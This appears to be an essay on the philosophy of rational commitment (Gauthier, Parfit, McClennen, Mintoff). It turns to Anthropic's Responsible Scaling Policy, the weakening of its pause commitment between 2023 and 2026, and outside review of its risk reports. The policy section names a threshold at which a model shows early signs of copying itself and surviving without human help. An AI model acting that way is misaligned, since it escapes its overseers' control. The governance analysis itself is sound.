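McClennen answers by treating Bill today and Bill tomorrow as two parties who can cooperate. Bill's later self gets 3 if Bill is resolute, but 0 if he is sophisticated. The later self therefore also gains from resoluteness, and helping Rose is its part in the cooperation. According to Verbeek, McClennen claims that resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best.

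They do agree that 3 is better than 0. But they also agree that 5 is better than 3, and tomorrow 5 and 3 will be the only outcomes left. Bratman's objection to Gauthier applies here too, because tomorrow Bill will control only what happens from then on. If McClennen replies that a rational agent considers the whole plan, he is assuming that separability is false, which a defender of separability will not grant.

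Andreou suggests that the disagreement depends on whether one evaluates acts and ways of deliberating as wholes or afresh at each stage. Evaluated as a whole, the best course of action Bill could sincerely plan is to get help and return it, and the best way of deliberating is the one that leads him to do so. Evaluated from tomorrow onward, however, staying at home is better, and so is a way of deliberating that lets him stay. She suggests that the best way of deliberating always leads to the best act, as long as one evaluates both in the same way. If so, it is misleading to say that the best way of deliberating leads to an inferior act, because that compares an evaluation of the whole with an evaluation of one stage.

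Both sides accept the same payoffs, so adding them up will probably not settle which kind of evaluation Bill should use. The payoffs do show that he is better off today if he is someone who will not reconsider tomorrow, provided Rose can tell that he is.

### McClennen's answer to the feigned cooperator

If Rose cannot tell, Bill can feign. McClennen calls Sayre-McCord's argument for deception "otherwise powerful" and tries to disarm it by supposing that everyone has a ring like the one in Plato's story, and that each person loses more when the others use theirs than he gains by using his own. Everyone is then better off if nobody uses a ring. Since people in the same position with the same information cannot have reason to reach opposite conclusions, he concludes that using the ring is not rational. In the same way, it would not be rational for a representative member of society to learn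 to look cooperative while being ready to defect, because it would be bad for everyone if everyone did it.

But Bill is choosing only for himself. His feigning does not cause others to feign, and in the earlier example with disguises, feigned cooperators lost nothing when others joined them. McClennen's argument has force among people who know that they all reason alike, but it gives one good liar little reason to be honest among people who do not reason as he does.

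McClennen allows for a harder case, in which only a few people can hide what they do and the rest will go on cooperating regardless. He expects the cooperators to respond by putting more resources into catching exploiters, cultivating a special hostility towards them, or trading only among themselves. Suppose Rose and her neighbours make anyone they expose lose 2, instead of just sending him away with nothing. Feigning then brings Bill 5 − 7d, and sincerity is better when d, the chance of exposure, is above about 29%, down from 40%. But the penalty now gives Bill part of his reason to be sincere, and somebody has to bear the burden of imposing it. McClennen had hoped that resolute people could do without such arrangements.

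He thinks that societies might get there by stages. People would rely on enforcement at first, build up a history of cooperation, and drop the enforcement as they came to see the benefits of keeping to the rules. But good behaviour under enforcement reveals little about how someone would behave without it. McClennen also says that his theory best fits public institutions, where people can see who breaks the rules and nobody knows which round will be the last. Bill's last harvest before Florida is a very different case, because he knows it is the last round.

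### When a resolute agent may reconsider

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep to a rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good. McClennen is open to the charge because he wants people to treat some rules as more than advice. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between maxims and the rules of a practice. A maxim summarises what has usually worked, so anyone can set it aside when it does not fit the case. The rules of a practice, such as baseball, determine what choices the participants have, and by taking part they give up the right to decide each case on its merits.

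McClennen replies that resolute people adopt rules for their results and can change them for the same reason, as long as they follow whatever procedure the practice provides. They may also reconsider when they learn something new about the outcomes, and they must continue with a plan only if events unfold as they expected. He adds that the case for being resolute is weaker for someone who doubts her own ability to choose rationally.

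Allowing Bill to reconsider creates a difficulty, because something unexpected happens on most days. If any piece of news lets him start again from scratch, he will compare 3 with 5 and stay at home, and Rose, who can foresee this, will not help him. So it matters what question he asks when he reconsiders. A suitable question is whether he would have adopted the plan had he known then what he knows now, which Verbeek mentions when explaining why new information can undo a plan.

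Suppose a storm damages Bill's roof overnight, and he will lose 1 if he helps Rose before repairing it. The deal is then worth 2 to him, so he would still have made it and should help. If he would lose 4, the deal leaves him 1 worse off than no deal, and he may stay at home. In this example, asking whether he would still have made the deal leads to the same answers as Gauthier's test for honouring an assurance. It also rules out the most tempting excuse, that he could get 5 by staying at home, because Bill knew that all along.

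Philosophers disagree about how much weight a plan has when the planner has learned nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who must choose between a beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course. Neither is better, but they are not equally good, because adding a day to the holiday would not settle the choice. If she plans the holiday and then feels like painting, Bratman would say there is general rational pressure to keep the plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. Andreou thinks rationality favours earlier intentions only when this is needed to avoid self-defeating behaviour. On her view, Kay may switch, but she should not keep switching until she has missed both.

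Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer shows where an earlier intention might be necessary. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings, each delivering slightly more current than the last. Every week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each step seems worth taking, and after enough steps he is in agony. If he plans in advance where to stop and keeps to the plan, he ends up rich and comfortable. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs such a plan. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web has to stop in time to finish the memo, but she doesn't have to decide beforehand exactly when.

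Bill's case is different, because going back on his plan would leave him with 5, which is not worse by his own standards. If Andreou's condition applies only to what he does tomorrow, it gives him no reason to help. If it also covers being the kind of person who would stay at home, then being that kind of person is self-defeating, because no one who can tell what he is like will help him.

Rose can accept a promise that leaves Bill some room to reconsider. She gains 3 if he returns her help and loses 2 if he does not, so the deal is worth making if she thinks the chance that he will have a good reason to stay at home is below 60%. But Bill decides whether the reason is good enough. A resolute farmer with a badly damaged roof and a feigned cooperator with a slightly damaged one will send her the same apology, and she will not know which one she helped unless she can inspect the roof.

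## Parfit's desert island: acting on a disposition that no longer pays

Rose would not need to inspect the roof if she could read Bill perfectly. Suppose she can, so feigning is impossible, and Bill has sincerely become disposed to help her tomorrow. She sees this and helps him today. The next morning he still has that disposition, but it can no longer benefit him. If he acts on it, he will end up with 3 instead of 5.

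In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier held that Bill should go and help, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle. Parfit tests it on dispositions other than trustworthiness. He thinks that merely seeming trustworthy would be better than being trustworthy, but grants, for the sake of argument, that people cannot deceive one another. He concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, which he calls rational irrationality.

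### The fatal threat

Two men live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is like. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats. He hopes to make the other man his slave by threatening to explode the bomb. The other man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages to become one. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both to pieces unless the other man gives him a coconut.

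Parfit first considers a principle that he finds in Gauthier's early work:

**A.** It is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed that doing so would make your life go better.

Suppose that freedom is worth 100 to the islander, slavery 20 and death 0, and that he puts the chance of a fatal lapse at 5%. Becoming a threat-ignorer is then worth 95 to him on average, compared with 20 for staying as he was. He had good reason to change, so under A it is rational for him to keep his coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, writing "We are unmoved" in his book.

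He later moved to a different principle:

**B.** It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.

B permits the islander to hand over the coconut, because once he hears the fatal threat, he no longer has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer was good for him. B also suits Gauthier's purposes, because it still supports keeping most promises. For example, becoming trustworthy has brought Bill 3 instead of 0, even after subtracting what he loses by helping Rose.

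One might object that the islander should have resolved to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Gauthier replies, and Parfit accepts, that any exception might have made the disposition less useful. A bomber who could see the exception would know which threats to make. Parfit adds that if threat-ignorers may make such exceptions, so may promise-keepers, which would defeat Gauthier's argument.

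Parfit then changes the story so that B fails too. Suppose the islander would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has made his life go better, even if it kills him now, so under B it is rational to keep the coconut. In case anyone thinks death is no worse than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the islander will soon be free if he gives up the coconut.

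Parfit grants that people who have gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to remain so when it becomes a burden. But he sees no sense in remaining a threat-ignorer merely because the disposition was once useful, when keeping it means losing one's life. He also argues that, by Gauthier's own standard, it is rational for the islander to lose this disposition, because he would benefit from being someone who loses dispositions when they become disastrous.

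That last argument is doubtful on an island where nobody can hide anything. If a bomber could see that the islander would stop ignoring threats once they became disastrous, he would make disastrous threats. But Parfit does not need the argument, because it is hard to believe that a man who gives up a coconut and goes home with his rescuers has made a mistake.

Gauthier's 1994 test for honouring assurances does better than B if it applies to one commitment at a time. Bill ends up better off by promising to help Rose and then helping her, while the islander gains nothing by resolving to ignore this particular threat. But Gauthier also applied the test to whole policies, and the islander's policy of ignoring threats has already saved his life.

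### Promises that one could break quickly and in secret

To avoid these cases, Parfit suggests, Gauthier could turn to a third principle:

**C.** It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

The islander's disposition is about to kill him, so C gives him no reason to act on it. But under C, Gauthier would also have to show that being trustworthy benefits people when they keep their agreements, and Parfit thinks he shows at most that it benefits them while they are negotiating. Sometimes people are doing both at once. If another neighbour is deciding whether to make a deal with Bill on the morning he owes Rose help, his trustworthiness is still useful to him. If nobody is, he would do best to lose it just long enough to break his promise. Breaking it would then be rational under C, because he would be acting on the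 disposition that was best for him at that moment.

Gauthier might reply that a trustworthy person cannot set the disposition aside. If Bill cannot break his promise, it makes no sense to say that he rationally ought to. Parfit answers with the islander, whose disposition may be so strong that he cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut. This might excuse him, but it would not make choosing to die rational. Parfit holds that people can act otherwise, in the relevant sense, as long as nothing stops them except their own desires or dispositions. Otherwise, if prior causes determine everything people do, every act would count as rational.

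### The parent and the robber

A case that Parfit names after the economist Thomas Schelling is also a problem for C. A robber tells a man that he will start killing the man's children unless he opens his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats are now useless and that the man is in no state to call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone and will probably leave. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

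Parfit and Gauthier agree that taking the drug is rational. Gauthier thinks the crazy acts are rational too, and points out that they are what convinces the robber. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows its effects. In this version, the beatings and the burning do nothing except harm. They still come from a disposition that is protecting the man at that moment, so they remain rational under C.

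This table shows which acts each principle makes rational.

| Act | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the fatal threat | Yes | No | No |
| Ignoring it after the disposition has saved one's life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping a promise one could break quickly and in secret | Yes | Yes | No |
| The drugged parent's destructive acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gauthier needs a principle with a "yes" in the third row and a "no" in the others, and none of the three principles has this pattern. He replies that "rationality" is a technical term in this dispute, so intuitions about the parent are irrelevant. Parfit answers that he was using the word in its ordinary sense, and that a stipulated meaning would make Gauthier's claim trivial.

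The parent is a weaker example than the islander because Gauthier could limit his principle to dispositions that work through a person's own reasoning, as Bill's does and a drug-induced frenzy does not. That would answer the case in the last row, but not the case of the islander, who is sane and knows exactly what will happen if he keeps the coconut.

### Whether a useful theory of rationality is a true one

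Gauthier also argued that people do better accepting his theory than the standard one, on which an act is rational when it is best for the agent. Parfit replies that on both theories it is rational to prepare in much the same way. Becoming trustworthy is an act, so if it is the best thing Bill can do today, it is rational on the standard theory too. The theories differ only on whether it is rational for him to help Rose tomorrow.

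Parfit allows that believing Gauthier's theory might still be an advantage. Someone who thinks it irrational to keep promises against their own interest may find it hard to become a person who keeps them, and may need something like hypnosis. In the first version of his argument, Gauthier began with the standard theory, claimed that by its standard people should switch to his own, and concluded that his own was true.

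The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected to this in a letter to Parfit. The two theories contradict each other, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, Gauthier's might be true, but a false theory's recommendation is no evidence for Gauthier's theory. The argument therefore doesn't support Gauthier's conclusion in either case.

Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, answers a similar dilemma from Parfit's earlier work by denying that the standard theory and Gauthier's conflict everywhere. They agree about choices made in fixed surroundings, and Gauthier counts the choice of a disposition as one of these. The standard theory could then be right about that choice and wrong about whether to keep a promise. This escapes the dilemma, although Mintoff and others object to treating the choice of a disposition as one made in fixed surroundings.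 Dean acknowledges that Gauthier still faces a more general problem, which is to explain why a theory's being bad for those who follow it should count against its truth.

Gauthier later stopped using the standard theory as a premise and argued for his own theory directly. Parfit thinks this argument assumes that if it is in people's interests to believe that certain acts are rational, that belief is true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be in their interests but still false. Gauthier accepts that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality. Parfit concludes that Gauthier could at most show his theory to be a useful illusion.

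Darwall traces the dispute to different starting points. Parfit defends a theory that starts with an aim, that one's life should go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by that aim. The best disposition may then lead to acts that are not the best. Gauthier's Inheritance Principle starts with the rational person and defines rational acts as those such a person is disposed to choose. Ethics has a similar division. Some consequentialists say that a good person will sometimes do the wrong thing out of love for a friend, while Aristotle's followers define right action by what a virtuous person would do.

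Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier judges which dispositions are rational by how well they serve the person's own preferences, and so measures them against an aim. Mintoff asks why Gauthier does not measure acts the same way, and finds no answer in Gauthier's work.

Gauthier's best attempt to show that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational came in an exchange about nuclear deterrence with the philosopher David Lewis, who thought it could be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour. Gauthier replied that to call an act irrational is to say that it should not be done, and that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. But Parfit points out that the policy requires only the disposition. Rose comes to Bill's field because of the disposition he has today. His work in her field tomorrow is an unwelcome side effect,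 which he can accept as part of the bargain without thinking it rational.

### MacIntosh's dilemma

If Bill can lose his trustworthiness for an hour when it suits him, Rose has little reason to rely on it. In *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) and *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh turns this into a dilemma about what a cooperative disposition could be.

Suppose first that Bill can drop the disposition. The reversion problem then arises, because he will drop it once Rose has helped him. She can foresee this, so having the disposition gets him nothing.

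Suppose instead that he cannot drop the disposition, because it is something like a hypnotic compulsion or an unbreakable habit. Rose can now depend on him, but he goes to her field because the compulsion or habit makes him go, against his preferences at the time. MacIntosh thinks that the man has rationally arranged to behave irrationally, and that his help is not really voluntary. Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people could keep their agreements freely and rationally, but this case would not show that they could do so freely or rationally.

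Gauthier could say that Bill should choose the disposition that is best over both days together. MacIntosh replies that which disposition is best changes once Rose has done her part, and that a rational person responds to the change.

Dean denies that there has been a relevant change, since Bill always knew that his turn to help would come. He finds it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one just because the situation arises. MacIntosh had already conceded that Bill learns nothing new. In his view, the effect of the disposition changes, because it could bring Rose to Bill's field today but can only send Bill to hers tomorrow. Both descriptions are accurate. Choosing between them means deciding whether benefits already received can count in favour of a later act, which was the original disagreement between Gauthier and his critics.

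MacIntosh's solution is again that Bill should come to want to help Rose. In *Two Gauthiers?* he admits that this has a drawback for Gauthier, because helping her would then be voluntary and rational but no longer constrained.

### Mintoff's reply

Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, starts with an ordinary agreement. Someone offers you thirty dollars now if you will mow his lawn for the next ten weeks while he is away. You sincerely agree, take the money and mow the lawn. Before you agreed, you had no reason to do the work, but few people would call you irrational for doing it afterwards. Mintoff asks how your intention to mow the lawn could have made mowing it rational.

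Sobel suggests that a person can make a decision irrevocable by force of will. Someone who wants to make sure she doesn't answer the door could handcuff herself to the stove, or do something similar in her head. Mintoff replies that the result would not be an intention. A woman in handcuffs may be struggling to reach the door. She cannot reconsider, however bad her mistake, and she does not make further plans for keeping herself captive. Mintoff therefore agrees with MacIntosh that a disposition of this kind forces behaviour without making it rational, but he does not think that sincere agreements work this way.

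Mintoff's answer to the dilemma is that an intention can be stable without being permanent. People normally keep their intentions without reconsidering them, but they can reconsider if they learn something relevant. Bill can abandon his plan, so if he helps Rose, he does so voluntarily. But when he formed the plan, he took into account that he would do better to stay at home once she had helped him. Mintoff therefore thinks Bill can rationally refuse to reopen a question he has already considered properly.

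For this to work, an intention has to be a reason for action independently of the agent's desires. Sobel thought this would be a kind of magic, in which people make an act rational just by intending it. Mintoff argues for it largely by elimination. He rejects the views that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs, that it works by removing the alternatives, and that it works by giving the agent a new preference, such as a wish to do what he decided to do. That leaves the possibility that intentions are themselves reasons, which he says deserves close examination. But the argument depends on the premise that mowing the lawn is rational. Kavka would say that a purely self-interested person who had been paid and had nothing more to gain should not mow it.

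Mintoff's reply also has to deal with the threat over the coconut. If the islander foresaw that the bomber might slip, and accepted the risk, then the fatal threat is not the relevant kind of surprise. The reasoning that leads Bill to go to Rose's field would then seem to let the islander refuse to reconsider, even though he will die. He is clearly free to reconsider only when the rescue party lands, assuming he had not expected it.

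Kavka's view of plans would allow the islander to abandon his sooner. According to Mintoff, Kavka thinks people should be prepared to change a plan when the stakes are significant and they learn that it can no longer achieve its purpose. The islander's plan was meant to prevent threats like this one, and it has failed. Bill's plan has succeeded, but it too serves no further purpose once Rose has gone home. If helping her would ruin him, Kavka's reasoning seems to allow him to abandon his plan as well. A commitment is therefore easier to defend when keeping it is a modest burden that the person foresaw than when the burden is very large.

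### A reason to become sincere

Bill still has just as much reason to become a sincere cooperator. If Rose can read him perfectly, Parfit and Gauthier would both advise him to become one. But Parfit's cases show that this advice does not by itself make it rational to help her the next day. The islander had an equally good reason to become a threat-ignorer, and that alone did not make it rational for him to ignore the threat.

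Bill might worry that he cannot become sincere while believing that the act itself will be irrational. Gauthier made a similar claim about deterrence, that nobody could form an intention to retaliate while thinking retaliation irrational. Mintoff notes that this could mean that nobody can form the intention and remain fully rational, which Kavka accepts because he thinks forming it involves some loss of rationality. It could also mean that nobody can form the intention at all, but this is false, because people can expose themselves to influences that will change how they think. Bill could pick up the habit of keeping his word by spending time among people who keep theirs.

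Rose needs to know whether he will come, not whether his help will be rational. To predict that, she has to judge how easily he could lose the disposition once her own work is done. A man who helps out of habit but privately thinks it a mistake may turn up every time, though he also has a reason to look for a way out, and that reason grows with the size of the job.

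## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Companies also make promises that become harder to keep as the job grows. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, promised to stop building more powerful models whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It hoped that other companies developing the most capable AI models would follow its example. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with weaker ones. Outsiders cannot see what Anthropic intended, but they can compare each version of the promise with the reasons the company gave for changing it.

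### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic made the promise in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels biologists use for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet these requirements.

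The policy also set out how a pause would begin and end. Each time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, Anthropic would run tests designed to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, training would stop. If closer analysis confirmed the danger, training would resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

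Two passages deal with what other developers might do. In a footnote, Anthropic said that it would not count other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own added. A catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make the same risk from Anthropic's acceptable. The other passage makes an exception for an "extreme emergency". If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor that declined to pause would not fit this description.

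Anthropic could also amend the policy. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting a test.

### How staff described its force

Anthropic drew attention to the promise. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, said that the company was adopting its own unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part. A 2023 staff post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, was slightly more guarded, describing the policy's levels as "implicitly" requiring a temporary pause. Outsiders also took it as a commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, says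 that in the first version Anthropic committed to pause if it could not implement adequate protections before reaching the next level.

One critic of the company reports that some employees went further in private, saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast. The image, from the story of Odysseus, implies a precommitment that Anthropic could not undo, and it fits the policy badly because the company's board could change it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was binding in this way, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He adds that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

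### A footnote about rivals

The nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the first version of its policy. A week after Anthropic published it, METR issued a general account of such policies. METR wrote that a developer could reserve the right to continue if careless rivals were rushing ahead, but would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this escape clause and that its work was no longer safe.

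The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no clause allowing it to lower its safeguards in response to ordinary rivals, but version 2.1 (March 2025) added one in a footnote. If a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

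A reader could easily have missed the footnote, although it was the clause that mattered most to whether Anthropic would pause. It is attached to a sentence about how the company amends the policy, and the policy's opening lines still describe a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The footnote probably dates from the rewrite of October 2024, since Anthropic's changelog does not list it among the changes in version 2.1. It is also missing from the changelog's long account of that rewrite.

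Critics had already noticed the policy loosening in other ways. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a response to the 2024 version, observed that Anthropic had replaced some specific safeguards with a requirement to argue that its safeguards were adequate. The post acknowledged that safeguards were hard to specify in advance, but argued that the change fit poorly with a policy meant to constrain the company.

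### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier commitment as one to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

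Anthropic's recommendations for all labs differ greatly from its own plans for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. It recommends that any lab with such a system make a strong argument that not even a leading state could steal it and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious research into security, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. These may be useful, but Anthropic could complete all of them without meeting the standard it recommends.

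Three new practices replaced the old structure of thresholds and required safeguards. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals against which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, though it says they are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in a Risk Report and explains whether the benefits justify them. If Anthropic judges that the industry's AI poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would create the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

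The third practice is outside review, in which reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic read a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish their judgement. Anthropic requires this only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

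| Version | When Anthropic had to pause or delay | What rivals' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | When it could not meet the safeguards for a model's level | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.1, March 2025 | When it could not meet the required safeguards, even by interim measures | Anthropic might lower the safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | In two situations defined by how it compares with competitors | Whether Anthropic has to delay at all |

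### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic describes the two situations in an appendix. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar expense, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

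The second promise resembles Gauthier's conditional cooperation, but the condition is stricter. In the cap trade, Rose cooperates when she thinks it more likely than not that Bill will. Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be about 66%. If the other labs adopted the same clause, each might also wait for evidence that the rest had moved first, which is the difficulty Mintoff found in Gauthier's definition.

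The appendix does not require a delay when Anthropic is tied with a less careful rival, which is when pausing would be hardest. Karnofsky accepts that these commitments do not solve the coordination problem and describes them as a signal of intentions. He says a lab can rarely be sure what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and then gave the Trust power to approve outside reviewers and to request reviews. A change in May dealt mainly with the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report. It also lets Anthropic share the complete text with as few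 as 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, which is still weaker than a commitment. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### The company's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others that the danger was real, but this mostly did not happen.

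One reason was that the test results were unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but had only a weak case for asking others to do the same. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The requirements at the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

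Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Its main argument for dropping the promise is that a pause by one careful lab could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful lab would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

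According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. He did not think either would be a good idea for Anthropic. He also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement, because staff who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger consequences nobody wanted. He thinks Risk Reports make it easier to be honest about danger.

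He rejects the suggestion that Anthropic is defecting first in a prisoner's dilemma. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. The labs could still be in a prisoner's dilemma if so, since each side in one can gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates. But if a rival would rather race than have everyone pause, no agreement with it would benefit both sides, and a constrained maximizer would have no reason to hold back for that rival's sake.

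### The charge of a broken promise

Many readers of Karnofsky's post were not persuaded, and several objected that he treated the change as a normal revision. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that it would stop if the safeguards were missing. One said Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that people had relied on, including when choosing careers. Another argued that if a company can rewrite a commitment whenever its leaders think keeping it unwise, it never had a commitment to pause. Karnofsky replied that the rewrite took about a year of hard work, so the company could hardly revise the policy at will.

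That reply answers only part of the objection. A slow procedure makes a company less likely to drop a promise on impulse, but it does not help when the company has a year's notice that the promise will become a heavy burden.

Other critics disputed the claim that a careful lab must keep up with careless ones. One argued that caution depends on what a developer does, so a lab that matches an incautious rival's pace is no longer cautious. Others doubted that Anthropic could persuade other companies to adopt rules it would not follow alone. Karnofsky had said that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause in certain circumstances, and a reader replied that the European Union's code of practice already tells companies to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Readers also pointed to the fortunes that Amodei and Karnofsky stood to gain when Anthropic went public.

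A defender of the revision answered that such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law, and that since this had become very unlikely, it made sense to rely on transparency instead. The people who designed the policies may have planned on legislation, but Anthropic's published 2023 commitment was not conditional on it. The Indian news site Firstpost took the critics' view in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026), reporting that the company had weakened a cornerstone of its safety policy.

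### What outsiders could check

Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report, but it is harder to check whether the report is right. Under version 3.0, outside reviewers have to say whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, and whether they disagree with any of its key claims. They also recommend ways to reduce the risk further. They must keep confidential information private but may otherwise publish their concerns. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review, but that it was already running pilots.

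In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also judged that the company's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to trust METR's account of that evidence.

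Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold. On 10 November 2026, it announced in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. An earlier version of the prospectus had said that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold counts as met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that it can plausibly attribute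 to automated research.

Under version 2.1, a model able to dramatically accelerate AI development would have needed at least security against theft by states. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could achieve this in time without a pause or something close to one. The old threshold depended on what a model could do, so Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 might have postponed the problem. But the company now expects such acceleration, which means it dropped the commitment to pause less than a year before saying it had met a closely related threshold.

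### Whether Anthropic meant to pause

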